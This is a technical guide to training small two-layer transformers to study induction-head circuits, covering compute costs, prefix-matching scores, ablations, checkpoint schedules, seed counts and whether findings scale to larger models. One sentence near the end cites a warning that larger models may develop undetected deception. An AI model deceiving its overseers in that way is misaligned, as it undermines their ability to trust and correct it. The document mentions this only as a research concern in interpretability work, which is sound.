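Leaving these techniques out adds little training time. In Brunborg's list of records, the smear module cut the time from 153.9 to 152.8 seconds, attention gates saved 0.3 seconds and the partial key offset saved 1.4. The bigram hash embedding saved more, 5.6 seconds out of 104.9. Another record came from removing the first layer's MLP, which saved 0.9 seconds. In the models of Fittschen and colleagues, the previous-token heads need that MLP to work.

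Brunborg's own record changes the model's task even more. While the GPUs train the model, the computer's otherwise idle CPUs build a table of which tokens followed each short sequence in 37 billion tokens of text. The model receives the most common continuations as hints and learns how much weight to give them. On passages from works such as *Moby-Dick* that appear one to five times in that text, the loss is between 0.03 and 0.19 nats with hints, compared with 3.4 to 4.6 without them. Much of the information about these passages is in the table rather than the model's weights. The hints also reduce the benefit of learning common word sequences or copying from the context, so the model is a poor subject for studying either.

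nanochat aims at a more capable model. Its main measure, defined in nanochat's *Leaderboard*, is the time eight H100s need to beat the largest GPT-2 on CORE, an average over 22 tests. Training the original took OpenAI a week in 2019 and cost about $43,000, so Karpathy's $73 run in January 2026 was about 600 times cheaper. *NanoChat Training Summary and Status* (2026), a machine-written log from June, puts the record at 1.65 hours, or about $40 at the same prices.

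Nanochat's single depth setting is convenient, but it is a drawback for interpretability because it determines all the other main settings, so two models of different depths differ in several ways at once. Karpathy also notes that many of nanochat's improvements come from the speedrun, so a researcher should read the model code before assuming that it has the textbook architecture. A plain GPT-2-style script is easier to interpret and, at this size, only minutes slower.

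### The cost of a whole project

A single run uses a small part of the total computing budget. Fittschen and colleagues used about 250 GPU-hours, or roughly $750 at $3 an hour, although a typical 100-million-word run took only 40 minutes. Their main experiment had 375 runs, combining five kinds of donor text, five donor sizes, five amounts of new text and three seeds. At the speed they report, these runs would take about 72 hours. Thirty longer runs, at 300 million words each, would have taken another 60, and testing learning rates at 100 million words adds about 34 more. A few long runs can therefore take nearly as much computing time as hundreds of short ones, so it makes sense to find out which comparisons matter before doing longer runs for any of them.

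Analyzing a model can take more compute than training it. By the formula, training Anthropic's one-layer model took about 1.7 × 10^15 operations. Training the transcoder, the readable substitute for its MLP, took about twelve times as many. The researchers used still more compute to estimate whether individual connections help or harm the model, testing a sample of 1,111 connections on a billion tokens. If each connection needed its own forward pass, that would take 6.4 × 10^18 operations, or about 40 hours at the speed above. Shortcuts exist for connections that lead straight to the logits, but the researchers still thought that measuring all 331 million connections would take too much compute.

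The running example needs much less analysis, because the researcher is looking for a known circuit. Each run has about 62 checkpoints up to 200 million tokens, with 22 from the standard schedule and 40 extra around the point where the circuit is expected to emerge. Ablating each of the 16 heads in turn and measuring the loss on a million tokens per checkpoint takes about 24 minutes per run. That is longer than the training takes, so it makes sense to calculate prefix-matching scores for every checkpoint first and ablate heads only where the scores change.

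The budget below covers the full set of ablations. The five texts are ordinary FineWeb, FineWeb sequences with low and high repetition reliability, and generated text with low and high reliability.

| Item | GPU-hours |
|---|---|
| Five learning rates on ordinary FineWeb | 1.2 |
| Five texts with three seeds each | 3.6 |
| Attention-only version with three seeds | 0.6 |
| Continuing three runs without a circuit to a billion tokens | 2.8 |
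| Ablating every head in every checkpoint of 18 runs | 7.1 |
| Total | 15.3 |

Bugs and repeated runs could easily double this, to about 30 hours or $90. The checkpoints take up 8 gigabytes per run, or about 145 gigabytes for all 18 runs. Saving fewer would take less space, but if something interesting turns up between two checkpoints, retraining may not reproduce it, because a repeated run may not follow exactly the same path. When Fittschen and colleagues reran two of their configurations with the same settings, the results differed slightly.

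## Checking that the circuit formed and finding out why it did not

Training the running example produces a loss curve and about 60 checkpoints. The loss falls whether or not an induction circuit forms, because much of the early improvement comes from learning common words and word pairs. The standard test therefore uses a repeated sequence of random tokens, which a model can predict only by using the repetition.

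### The prefix-matching score

The test sequence is n random tokens followed by the same n tokens again. At each position i in the second copy, an induction head should attend to position i − (n − 1), which holds the token that followed the current one the first time. The score is the head's average attention to these targets:

score = (1 ÷ n) × sum, for i from n + 1 to 2n, of the attention from i to i − (n − 1)

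Here is a small case with n = 4 and the sequence k q m z k q m z:

| Position | Token | Target | Attention of an induction head | Evenly spread attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | k | position 2 (q) | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 6 | q | position 3 (m) | 0.90 | 0.17 |
| 7 | m | position 4 (z) | 0.70 | 0.14 |
| 8 | z | position 5 (k) | 0.60 | 0.13 |
| Score | | | 0.75 | 0.16 |

Real tests use longer sequences, where chance is much lower. Fittschen and colleagues average over 16 sequences with n = 128 and put chance at 1/128, or about 0.008. They call a head an induction head if it scores above 0.3, and a previous-token head if its average attention to the preceding position is above 0.5. An untrained model has an induction score of about 0.006.

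These thresholds are conventions. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026) requires an induction head's attention to the target to be at least 50 times what evenly spread attention would give. For the paper's 256-token sequences, that is an attention of about 0.2. Pythia 1B has three induction heads by this rule and six if the required ratio is 30. The running example has only 16 heads, so the researcher can report every score and check whether the conclusion holds at a different threshold.

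A high score can also be a false positive, especially in very short contexts, where random attention can score high by chance. Aoyama and colleagues simulated the score that random attention exceeds only 1% of the time and got 0.72 at a context size of 4 and 0.35 at 8, so a threshold of 0.3 is too low for both. Picking the best head makes a false positive more likely. If 16 random heads each have a 1% chance of passing, at least one will pass about 15% of the time.

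If the block length is fixed, a head can also score well by using the positional shortcut. With n = 128, a head that always attends 127 positions back gets a perfect score, so the researcher should repeat the test with several values of n, such as 50, 90 and 128.

### What the attention pattern leaves out

A head can attend to the right token without improving the model's predictions. When Fittschen and colleagues replaced the first MLP's output with its average, an induction head's prefix-matching score rose from 0.70 to 0.80, but the model's copying loss worsened from 6.2 to 7.8 nats. Researchers therefore need other measures. The last column gives the step at which each measure should start to improve in the running example, according to the separate formulas that Aoyama and colleagues fitted.

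| Measure | What it shows | What it misses | Expected start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix-matching score | Whether a head attends to the right position | Whether the head copies what it finds | 3,300 |
| Logit attribution | Whether a head's output directly raises the right logit | Effects that pass through later components | 3,800 |
| Mean rank of the right token | Whether the whole model is getting closer to the right answer | Which head is responsible | 3,400 |
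| Recall accuracy | How often the model ranks the right token first | Any improvement short of first place | 10,600 |
| Ablation | Whether predictions depend on a head | Heads that others can replace | – |

To calculate logit attribution, the researcher multiplies a head's output by the matrices that map it to the logits, then compares the boost to the correct token with the boosts to the other tokens in the test sequence. In the running example, this leaves out any effect the head has through the second layer's MLP.

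Recall accuracy is the easiest measure to misread, because low accuracy on random tokens is not enough to conclude that the circuit is missing. A model that moves the right token from rank 50,257 to rank 2 has learned a great deal, but its accuracy is still zero. In experiments by Aoyama and colleagues, a model trained with a batch size of 512 appeared to have failed at the task when judged by accuracy, but the right token's mean rank improved abruptly. Accuracy can also stay low in much larger models. In Xu's test, which hides one repeated pair in random filler, three models with about a billion active parameters were right only 1 to 5% of the time, although all three had clear induction heads.

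### Removing heads

Ablation tests whether the model depends on a head. Because removing any head does some damage, Xu also removes the same number of randomly chosen heads from the same layers. In a GPT-2-style model with 124 million parameters, removing six selected heads cut accuracy from 16.1% to 0.85%. Removing six random heads cut it to 10.6%, so more than a third of the drop was not specific to the selected heads. Three of the six selected heads were previous-token heads, and removing any one of them lowered accuracy by at most one percentage point. Removing any one of the three induction heads lowered it by 5 to 10 points.

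Removing heads one at a time can make a circuit look unimportant. Xu trained a 51-million-parameter model on TinyStories with an added task, in which the model had to recall a code word from earlier in the text. Four heads did most of the work:

| Heads removed | Accuracy on the recall task |
|---|---|
| None | 84% |
| Any one of the four | 60 to 83% |
| All four | 15% |
| Four other heads in the same layer | 85% |

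In the running example, if two of the eight second-layer heads are induction heads, the other six form only 15 pairs, so the researcher can test every pair as a control instead of relying on one random choice.

Ablation can also show whether the two halves of the circuit are connected. When Fittschen and colleagues removed both previous-token heads from a model, the score of one induction head fell from 0.70 to 0.01. The running example needs a finer version of this test because GPT-2's position vectors allow a second algorithm. The finer test involves removing the first-layer head's output from only the second-layer head's keys, and then from only its queries. If the score falls sharply when the output is removed from the keys, the model has the textbook circuit.

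Some necessary heads never pass the attention test. Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, describes a head in OLMoE, a model that uses only some of its parameters for each token. The head attends to the earlier occurrence of the current token, one position before the target of an induction head. Its induction ratio never rose above 1, yet removing it lowered accuracy by 3.2 percentage points from a baseline of about 5%, while removing random heads lowered it by 0.5 points. Attention to position i − n is also worth measuring, since a head with this pattern could supply the position that the second algorithm needs.

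### When to save checkpoints

The table converts Aoyama and colleagues' schedule to the running example's steps and adds the closely spaced checkpoints around the point where the circuit is expected to form.

| Tokens | Steps | Interval | Checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250,000 and 500,000 | 15 and 31 | – | 2 |
| 1M to 9M | 61 to 549 | 1M tokens | 9 |
| 10M to 90M | 610 to 5,493 | 10M tokens | 9 |
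| 25M to 90M (added) | 1,500 to 5,500 | 100 steps | 41 |
| 100M and 200M | 6,104 and 12,207 | 100M tokens | 2 |
| 300M to 1B, if the run continues | 18,311 to 61,035 | 100M tokens | 8 |

The circuit may form outside the added window, especially on altered text, so it helps to compute the scores during training. A test on 16 sequences of 256 tokens takes about a twelfth of the arithmetic of one training step, so running it every 50 steps adds less than 0.2% to the training compute. The script can save an extra checkpoint whenever the best score has risen by 0.05 since the last one.

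Aoyama and colleagues find the emergence point with a three-part line, while earlier studies used the steepest slope or the first score above a threshold. These methods give different training steps for the same run, so all runs need the same rule. A three-part line has a first bend even when the curve is only noise, so the researcher should first check that the head's score ends up above the threshold.

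The participation ratio may give an earlier sign that a head is about to form. It measures how many different directions a head's outputs cover, which Xu calculates from 2,000 test sequences, and it is close to 1 if the head writes nearly the same vector every time. For the strongest induction head in Pythia 1B, it rose from 2.6 to 27 between 134 and 536 million tokens, while the attention ratio was still only 3.9 at 1.07 billion. The next checkpoint Xu tested was at 6.3 billion tokens, so the participation ratio might rise only shortly before the attention ratio does. It also rises for other kinds of specialized heads, so researchers can use it to decide where to save more checkpoints but not to identify an induction head.

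Very early checkpoints need 32-bit precision. Xu found that some attention values in Pythia 1B were too small for 16-bit numbers to represent, which made the ratios undefined.

### How many seeds to run

A head's number is arbitrary, because swapping two heads in a layer, along with their weights, leaves the model's predictions unchanged. Fittschen and colleagues trained three models whose layers started with identical weights but which had different initial embeddings, data orders and tokenizers. Induction heads formed at 12 of the 144 head positions, and no position had one in more than one model. Identical initial weights in the layers are therefore not enough to determine where induction heads form, so the agreement on head 6 in Nanda's toy models may also depend on their shared data order.

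The circuit can also form in different layers from one seed to the next. Xu trained the 51-million-parameter model from six seeds, and all six models learned the recall task. In five of them, Xu's method selected heads only in the last three of the eight layers. In the other, it selected heads only in the first layer, and removing all 32 heads in the last two layers left accuracy at 94%.

A claim about "head 6" applies to only one training run, so a researcher making a claim about an architecture has to match heads across runs by what they do. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained 50 copies of each of their 2-, 4- and 8-layer designs. They compared each head's attention patterns on 100 prompts with those of heads in the same layer of other copies, took the highest similarity in each copy, and averaged these values. In an 8-layer model,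 the average was 1.0 in the first layer and about 0.70 in the fifth. Heads were less consistent across copies in deeper models. Training with AdamW's weight decay instead of plain Adam made them more consistent.

These similarities are probably somewhat too high, because the method always takes the best match and several heads can match the same one. Bali and colleagues also found that heads in early and late layers resemble their neighbors, which makes a good match easy to find. Similarity fell as prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens, and induction needs prompts long enough to contain a repetition. For the running example, prefix-matching scores are a better way to match heads.

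Three seeds are a reasonable minimum, but they support only modest claims. If the circuit forms in all three runs, the true rate could still be as low as 37%, because at that rate three runs would all succeed about 5% of the time (0.37³ ≈ 0.05). If it forms in ten runs out of ten, the lower limit is 74%. Comparisons between texts need fewer runs if the effect is large. If the text made no difference and three of six runs succeeded, all three successes would fall on the first text, and none on the second, one time in 20. With five runs on each text and five successes, the same split would occur one time in 252.

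The running example uses the same three seeds for every text and adds two more wherever the results are mixed. Adding two seeds for all five texts would take about 2.3 GPU-hours, or $7.

PolyPythias lets researchers check a finding across seeds in models that trained for much longer. For example, *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) used all 154 checkpoints from the nine extra runs of the 14-million-parameter model to examine whether heads that help resolve ambiguous words appear at similar times and places. A difference between two of these runs could come from either the initial weights or the data, because the seed changes both. van der Wal and colleagues point out that the training code shuffles documents before packing them, so different seeds produce different sequences, not just the same ones in another order. Agreement between seeds on test questions was highest, at about 0.7, near step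 1,000, so models that look alike when induction heads form may still diverge later.

### Circuits that change after they form

An induction circuit can keep working while the heads in it change. In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu tested every head in Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE at up to ten points in training. The overlap between the first and final circuits (the number of heads in both divided by the number in either) was 0.33, 0.33 and 0.29. The attention ratios of the two strongest induction heads in OLMoE's first circuit fell from 165 and 156 to 3 and 1 by the end. No head dropped out in OLMo, where the overlap was low because the circuit grew from one head to three.

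Some heads that stopped passing the test were still useful. Three heads in Pythia switched to attending to the first token. Removing them lowered accuracy by 10.2 percentage points when the circuit formed, but made almost no difference at the end of training. OLMoE's two strongest early heads switched to attending to the previous occurrence of the current token. Removing one of these from the final model still lowered accuracy by 3.1 points.

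Xu studied one run of each model, and the final circuits contained only three or four heads, so a single head changes the overlap considerably. Other thresholds gave overlaps from 0.2 to 0.5. Turnover also isn't inevitable. The 124-million-parameter model in *Spectral Probe-Circuits* was trained on FineWeb and then for 8,000 steps on another web corpus, and the same five heads passed the test before and after training on the second corpus.

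The researcher should therefore test all 16 heads at every checkpoint, because tracing only the final induction heads back through training would miss any that dropped out earlier. The example runs stop at 200 million tokens, when the circuit has only just formed. Continuing one ordinary FineWeb run to a billion tokens takes about another hour and shows whether the circuit still uses the same heads.

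Heads with the same basic function can also specialize. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) followed the heads of a two-layer attention-only model trained on part of the Pile. They nudged the weights of one head at a time and measured how much the loss rose on average. A small rise means many settings of the weights work about equally well, which they interpret as a sign that the head's computation is simple. The loss rose little for induction heads and a lot for heads that had memorized many word sequences.

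The model had two induction heads with nearly identical scores on ordinary training text, but one scored clearly higher on computer code. When Wang and colleagues removed each head in turn, the predictions that suffered most from losing the higher-scoring one more often involved punctuation and special characters. The researchers' estimates assume the model is at a minimum of the loss, which is unlikely during training, so they trust the ranking of the heads more than the numbers. The ablations are stronger evidence that the heads specialized.

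Their model also formed previous-token heads before induction heads, whereas in the simplified model of Muşat and colleagues, attention to the previous token sharpens last. The difference may come from training on real text, where knowing the previous token helps predict the next one even without an induction head. The closely spaced checkpoints would show which order holds in a model with MLPs.

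### In-context learning that appears and fades

In some tasks, the ability itself disappears along with the circuit's contribution. *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2023) repeated Chan and colleagues' character-labeling experiment, but trained for much longer than their 500,000 steps. The models gradually stopped using the labels in the context and relied on memorized ones, while the training loss kept falling. This happened even when every context contained the answer, so copying alone would have been enough.

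The method that replaces copying may still use the context. In a simplified version of the task, *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) found that the final model remembered which label belonged to each item but also used the list of labels in the context. This method and copying coexisted from about 3 million to 20 million training sequences. Unlike an ordinary accuracy test, swapping the labels in the context can distinguish the two during that period, because a model that copies will follow the swap.

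*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) recounts two explanations for why a model may first copy from its context and later rely on memorization. In one, the model learns to copy faster than it memorizes, and a penalty on the induction mechanism later favors memorizing. In the other, copying is more accurate for rare classes until the model has seen enough examples of them. *An evolutionary perspective on modes of learning in Transformers* (2025) found the opposite order in models fitting sine curves, which relied first on their weights and only later on the context.

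A model trained on web text is unlikely to switch completely to memorizing, because new names keep appearing and the running example never repeats its training data. The risk is greater when a model trains on a small story dataset many times. In that case, the researcher should keep measuring induction until the end of the run instead of stopping at the first high score.

### Diagnosing a run without the circuit

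If no head passes, the researcher should test the measurement script on gelu-2l before changing the model. Gelu-2l's start token shifts every position by one but doesn't change the distance to the target. Next, the researcher should use the same code to train a model on random repeated sequences, with a few hundred different tokens and varying block lengths. A model can lower its loss on this task almost only through induction. If the circuit forms, the architecture and training code can support it, and the problem is more likely to be the web text or the training settings. If it doesn't, the researcher should first inspect the attention mask and position code.

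A broken position encoding alone can stop the circuit. In rotary encoding, some parts of each query and key rotate faster than others. When Fittschen and colleagues removed the fastest-rotating parts from a previous-token head, the head's score fell from 0.99 to 0.08. The running example uses learned position vectors, so the equivalent bug would be giving every token the same position number.

When a circuit doesn't form, it is easy to confuse a bad learning rate with a run that was too short. Fittschen and colleagues tried seven learning rates from 0.00003 to 0.003 on a million words of artificial bracket text, and all of them gave a perplexity of 257 or 258. With ten million words, the best rate gave 69. If changing the learning rate makes no difference, the run is probably too short.

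If the first layer has no previous-token head, the researcher can copy a working first layer into the model and continue training to see whether the missing head was holding back the rest of the circuit. Singh and colleagues supplied finished parts during training for the same purpose.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The script misses head 6 in gelu-2l | Faulty measurement | Check the start token and the target position |
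| The loss soon falls close to zero | The mask lets the model see later tokens | Change the last token. Earlier logits must stay the same |
| Earlier tokens never affect predictions | The mask blocks too much | Change one earlier token. The last logits must change |
| No previous-token head, even on random repeated sequences | Faulty position code | Shuffle the earlier tokens. The first layer's output at the last position must change |
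| No previous-token head, but the position code works | The first half of the circuit has not formed | Copy in a working first layer and continue training |
| Scores are flat, but the loss is falling normally | Too few steps | Continue to a billion tokens |
| Scores are high, but recall accuracy is near zero | Copying is weak or still improving | Check logit attribution and mean rank, then train longer |
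| No circuit at a context size of 32 or less | Context too short | Train with 512 tokens and the same seed |
| The circuit forms on FineWeb but not on altered text | Unreliable repetition | Raise reliability in generated text and keep everything else fixed |
| Scores are high at only one block length | Positional shortcut | Vary the distance between the two copies |
| The loss falls more slowly than in comparable runs | Learning rate too low | Double the rate and compare at the same step |
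| The loss spikes or stops falling early | Learning rate too high or an unstable run | Halve the rate, then try another seed |

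## How far findings in small models hold for larger ones

If the running example shows that unreliable repetition stops the induction circuit from forming, that finding would apply to two-layer models with 32 million parameters. Most researchers would want to know whether it also holds for models with billions of parameters. Larger models certainly have induction heads, but researchers disagree about how much those heads contribute to in-context learning, a term with two meanings.

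"In-context learning" can mean that a model's predictions improve later in the context. The token-loss difference, the gap between the losses on the 50th and 500th tokens, measures this. The term can also mean few-shot learning, where the prompt contains several solved examples of a task, such as countries paired with their capitals, and the model has to solve a new case. Evidence about one is often weak evidence about the other.

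### What Olsson and colleagues showed at each size

Olsson and colleagues mainly used the token-loss difference. They graded their own evidence for two claims, a modest one and a strong one:

| Claim about induction heads | Small attention-only models | Small models with MLPs | Full-scale models |
|---|---|---|---|
| They provide some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
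| They provide most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

The causal evidence came mostly from ablations of the small models, and ablations are harder to interpret in models with MLPs. In an attention-only model with fixed attention patterns, the heads' contributions are nearly additive, so removing one head measures how much it contributes. But an MLP might work well enough with input from either of two heads, so removing only one would have little effect.

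The main evidence from the full-scale models, which had up to 13 billion parameters, was that induction heads formed in the same training window as the jump in the token-loss difference. Olsson and colleagues also found heads in the largest model that both copied random tokens and did more abstract matching. One attended to the matching word in another language during translation. Another put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines with the same pattern, for example attending from "January bird" to "April fish" rather than to "grey bird". A few chosen heads can show that such behavior exists, but not how much of in-context learning it explains.

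"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" argues by analogy that induction heads probably drive in-context learning in large models as they do in small ones, because the two looked alike on every measurement. The paper also identifies the most serious objection to this argument. Larger models have more heads, and other kinds of head that combine information across layers might form in the same training window and contribute more to in-context learning than induction heads do.

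### Removing induction heads from larger models

*Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (Crosbie and Shutova, 2024) reports the missing induction-head ablations on Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. In one task, the model had to label four-letter sequences "Foo" if they repeated two letters (X H X H) and "Bar" if they were random. The table shows Llama's accuracy after ten examples, where guessing would give 50%.

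| Task | Full model | 3% of heads removed, highest prefix-matching scores | Only their induction attention blocked | 3% of heads removed, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition (X H X H) | 91.3 | 51.5 | 58.7 | 79.7 |
| Recursion (V D D D) | 91.5 | 52.9 | 58.9 | 84.6 |
| Word pairs (fruit, then animal) | 99.4 | 69.4 | 82.2 | 98.3 |

The random heads came from the same layers as the induction heads, so the layer alone can't explain the difference. Blocking only the attention to tokens that had followed similar tokens caused more than half the damage in each task. This is good evidence that an 8-billion-parameter model uses induction to match patterns.

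Other tests support a causal role for induction heads, but not a dominant one. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that ablating every induction head reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to guessing on artificial token sequences. A model with 3 billion parameters did much worse than before but still beat chance. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) covers eight small open models and reports that removing the strongest induction head harmed copying, but removing the MLP in the same layer did at least comparable damage. In Pythia 70M, the copying score fell by 1.41 without the head and by 2.16 without the MLP.

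### Function vector heads

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function vector (FV) heads in 12 models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters. FV heads carry a representation of the task, for example "give the opposite". To find them, the researchers averaged each head's output over many prompts with correct examples. They then shuffled the answers in the prompts, so that the examples no longer showed the task, and replaced one head's output with its stored average. The more this raised the probability of the right answer, the higher the head's FV score.

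Induction heads and function vector (FV) heads are mostly distinct. In seven of the 12 models, no head was in the top 2% for both induction and FV scores. But the scores are correlated, and a typical FV head ranks around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction. Removing the strongest induction heads can therefore also remove heads that help through function vectors.

Yin and Steinhardt separated the effects of induction heads and function-vector (FV) heads by sparing the top 2% of one kind when they removed the other. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads then lowered few-shot accuracy only about as much as removing random heads did, while removing FV heads still lowered it substantially. In the 70-million-parameter model, the two kinds mattered about equally, so testing only that model would have led to the wrong conclusion about the larger ones.

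By contrast, the token-loss difference depended more on induction heads than on FV heads in models with more than 345 million parameters, although the gap narrowed as the models got larger. The choice of measure explains much of the disagreement with Olsson and colleagues, but it can't explain the disagreement with Crosbie and Shutova, who also tested few-shot learning. They did not spare the FV heads. In their pattern tasks, the right label was also already in the prompt, so a head could find a similar example and copy its label, whereas Yin and Steinhardt asked for answers that the prompt didn't contain.

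A later paper, *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026), repeats the ablations on an ordinary model, one that gained layers during training and one that runs some layers repeatedly. In all three, FV heads again mattered more than induction heads for few-shot learning, though induction heads mattered more in the two unusual designs than in the ordinary one.

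In larger models, the term "induction head" may cover more than one mechanism. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes token-level induction heads, which copy exact text, from concept-level induction heads, which copy whole words or names and support word-by-word translation. When the researchers removed the token-level heads, models paraphrased passages that they would otherwise have repeated verbatim.

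### Whether few-shot learning grows out of induction

In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 and function vector (FV) heads at around step 16,000, or 34 billion tokens. Many FV heads had high induction scores early in training and lost them later. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that learning induction may help models develop function vectors. If so, a small model would still show the early stage of that process.

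Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested this by weakening the training signal for copying. They trained billion-parameter models on the Pile but left out of the loss every token that completed a repeated pair, 31.7% of the total. Those tokens stayed in the input. After 5,000 steps, a model trained this way continued repeated random sequences correctly 13% of the time, compared with 94% for an ordinary model. Leaving out the same number of random positions instead made almost no difference.

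The altered model could still learn from few-shot prompts. On 34 tasks that require more than copying, it averaged 19.5%, compared with 20.6% for the ordinary model. When no example in the prompt had the same answer as the question, the altered model scored 22.1% and the ordinary one 15.1%, so some of the ordinary model's success had come from copying answers. FV heads also formed in the altered model. Because it still had some weak induction heads and the main comparison used one seed, these results don't rule out induction heads as a stepping stone to FV heads, but strong copying is evidently unnecessary.

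The experiment also separates the two meanings of in-context learning. The token-loss difference got worse as the altered model trained, even though its few-shot accuracy matched the ordinary model's. In the ordinary model, the sudden jump disappeared when the researchers measured only tokens that copying could not predict. The jump that Olsson and colleagues saw in models of every size probably came mostly from the models learning to copy.

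### What stays the same across sizes

Some findings hold across a wide range of models. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, examined 1,418 checkpoints of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. Most were transformers, but some used Mamba or RWKV, architectures without standard attention heads. They tried to predict the log-probability that each model gave to a word from how common the word is, how often it follows the previous four words, and how similar its meaning is to the context.

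Word frequency dominated first, and when its influence peaked, the three predictors together explained 86 to 98% of the variance, depending on the model. Its influence then fell while that of the preceding words grew, until both leveled off. Every model went through the same phases. In a matched comparison of the three designs, predictions from different designs and seeds correlated at 0.93 or more from step 80 onward.

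A small model is therefore a good guide to the order in which larger ones learn simple word statistics. It is less reliable for what they learn later, because the three predictors explained less of the largest models' behavior late in training. Similar predictions also don't imply similar circuits, since models without attention heads went through the same phases.

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) studied the circuits that Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters use for four simple tasks. They searched each checkpoint for the smallest set of connections that kept at least 80% of the model's performance. One task was to complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

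Models with 160 million or more parameters solved this task in much the same way. Induction heads or heads that detect repeated names signal that John has occurred twice, and S-inhibition heads pass this information to name-mover heads, which attend to Mary and copy her name. Individual heads gained and lost these roles during training, as in Xu's models, but the algorithm stayed the same. In Pythia 160M, one head became a name mover after 4 billion tokens and stopped being one at 30 billion. Larger models tended to use more components, and model size correlated with circuit size at 0.6 to 0.9.

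These results support using small models, but not ones as small as the running example. Pythia 70M never learned the name task. The algorithm for that task has three attention steps in a row, or four if it starts with an induction circuit, so it can't fit in two layers. Tigges and colleagues also warn that all their models share an architecture and training setup, and that harder tasks might allow more varied solutions. The shared batch and context sizes matter because they predict when induction heads form far better than model size does, as the emergence formula shows.

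### Abilities that need long training

Small models usually train for a short time, so an apparent effect of size may come from training length. *From Copying to Composition* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tests 17 models with prompts that define invented word endings, such as "-or" for big, "-um" for one and "-nak" for many. The prompt shows "big one zud" as "zud-or-um" and asks for "big many wug". Copying the nearest example gives "wug-or-um", while applying the definitions gives "wug-or-nak".

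Pythia 12B preferred the copied answer, but the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B preferred the right one, so size did not decide the outcome. Between 336 and 630 billion training tokens, the word "many" began to influence OLMo-2-7B's choice more than the misleading example did. Its accuracy passed chance only at about 1.5 trillion tokens, 1,500 times the longest run planned for the running example.

In a smaller model, Yang and colleagues penalized ten heads that favored copying for attending to the misleading ending. Those heads almost stopped attending to it, but the model still could not write the right form. So even a complete understanding of the copying circuit would not explain how a model learns to combine definitions.

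### The argument over small models

When Nanda released his toy models, he gave two reasons for studying them. They may contain circuits that also appear in larger models, as induction heads do, and reverse-engineering the models shows researchers which tools and ideas work. He was less sure of the second reason, because some techniques that succeed in toy models work less well in larger ones. He still thought the lessons would generalize well enough to justify a lot of exploration, provided researchers tested how far they generalized.

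The best argument for studying frontier models instead is that the most worrying behavior may not exist in small ones. Barez and colleagues warn that models may develop untraceable reasoning and undetected deception as they grow. Researchers can't study how a model plans to deceive someone by using a two-layer model that can barely continue a paragraph.

That argument is convincing for deception but not for questions about training. Few people can retrain a frontier model on altered text, let alone from several seeds. Şahin and colleagues had to control the training loss to test whether copying comes first, so observing a finished model would not have been enough. A small model is useful when it shows the behavior in question and the researcher needs to change how the model learned it.

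Small models are also useful for developing methods, because a method can work on larger models even if the findings from small ones don't hold there. Parameter decomposition, for example, splits each weight matrix into a sum of simple pieces, each of which maps one direction in the input vector to one direction in the output. For any input, removing most of the pieces should leave the prediction unchanged.

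Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, first decomposed a two-layer model with one head per layer, trained on a task that requires induction. The method found the circuit they expected. Each query and key matrix needed only one piece, as did the first layer's values. The second layer's values needed 11, probably because they had to distinguish 128 tokens. Christensen and Smith then decomposed GPT-2 small using just two sentences, about Kobe Bryant and Tiger Woods. Suppressing one or two pieces made the model much less likely to name the right sport for one athlete but hardly affected its prediction for the other.

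The method had to change for Goodfire's 67-million-parameter model. Earlier versions removed random combinations of pieces to check that they were dispensable, and Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues replaced this with their adversarial search. The larger model also had computations spread over several attention heads, which is impossible in a toy model with one head per layer. The researchers used the result to edit how the model predicts emoticons, which is a more demanding test than describing a circuit.

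A model with 67 million parameters is still tiny, and weight-sparse training, another promising method, has its own scaling limit. A method that can't recover a known circuit isn't worth scaling up, but recovering one doesn't guarantee that the method will work on a larger model.

### Testing a prediction on larger models

The running example can produce a prediction that tests on larger models could prove wrong. In the three ordinary FineWeb runs, the researcher removes the induction heads and measures how much the loss rises on tokens that complete a repeated pair and on all other tokens. Suppose the rise is 10 to 14 times as large on the tokens that complete a repeated pair. A cautious prediction is that this ratio will be above 5 in larger models, and the researcher should write it down before testing any of them.

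Pythia 410M, Pythia 1.4B and Stanford's GPT-2 Medium are suitable because they differ in size, training text and position encoding. The test then has four steps:

1. Select every head with a prefix-matching score above 0.3, the same rule as in the small model.
2. Run each model on the same million tokens of held-out FineWeb, and find the repeated pairs with that model's own tokenizer. About 125,000 tokens should complete one.
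3. Compare the selected heads with ten random sets of the same size from the same layers.
4. Test both Pythia models at step 2,000 as well as at the end of training.

At the speed assumed for the training runs, this takes about 35 minutes on one GPU. The early checkpoints help separate the effect of model size from that of training length. If the prediction holds at step 2,000 but fails at the end of training, longer training is the likely reason. If it fails at both checkpoints in the 1.4-billion-parameter model but holds in the smaller one, size is more likely. A failure in GPT-2 Medium alone would suggest that its training text or architecture is the cause.

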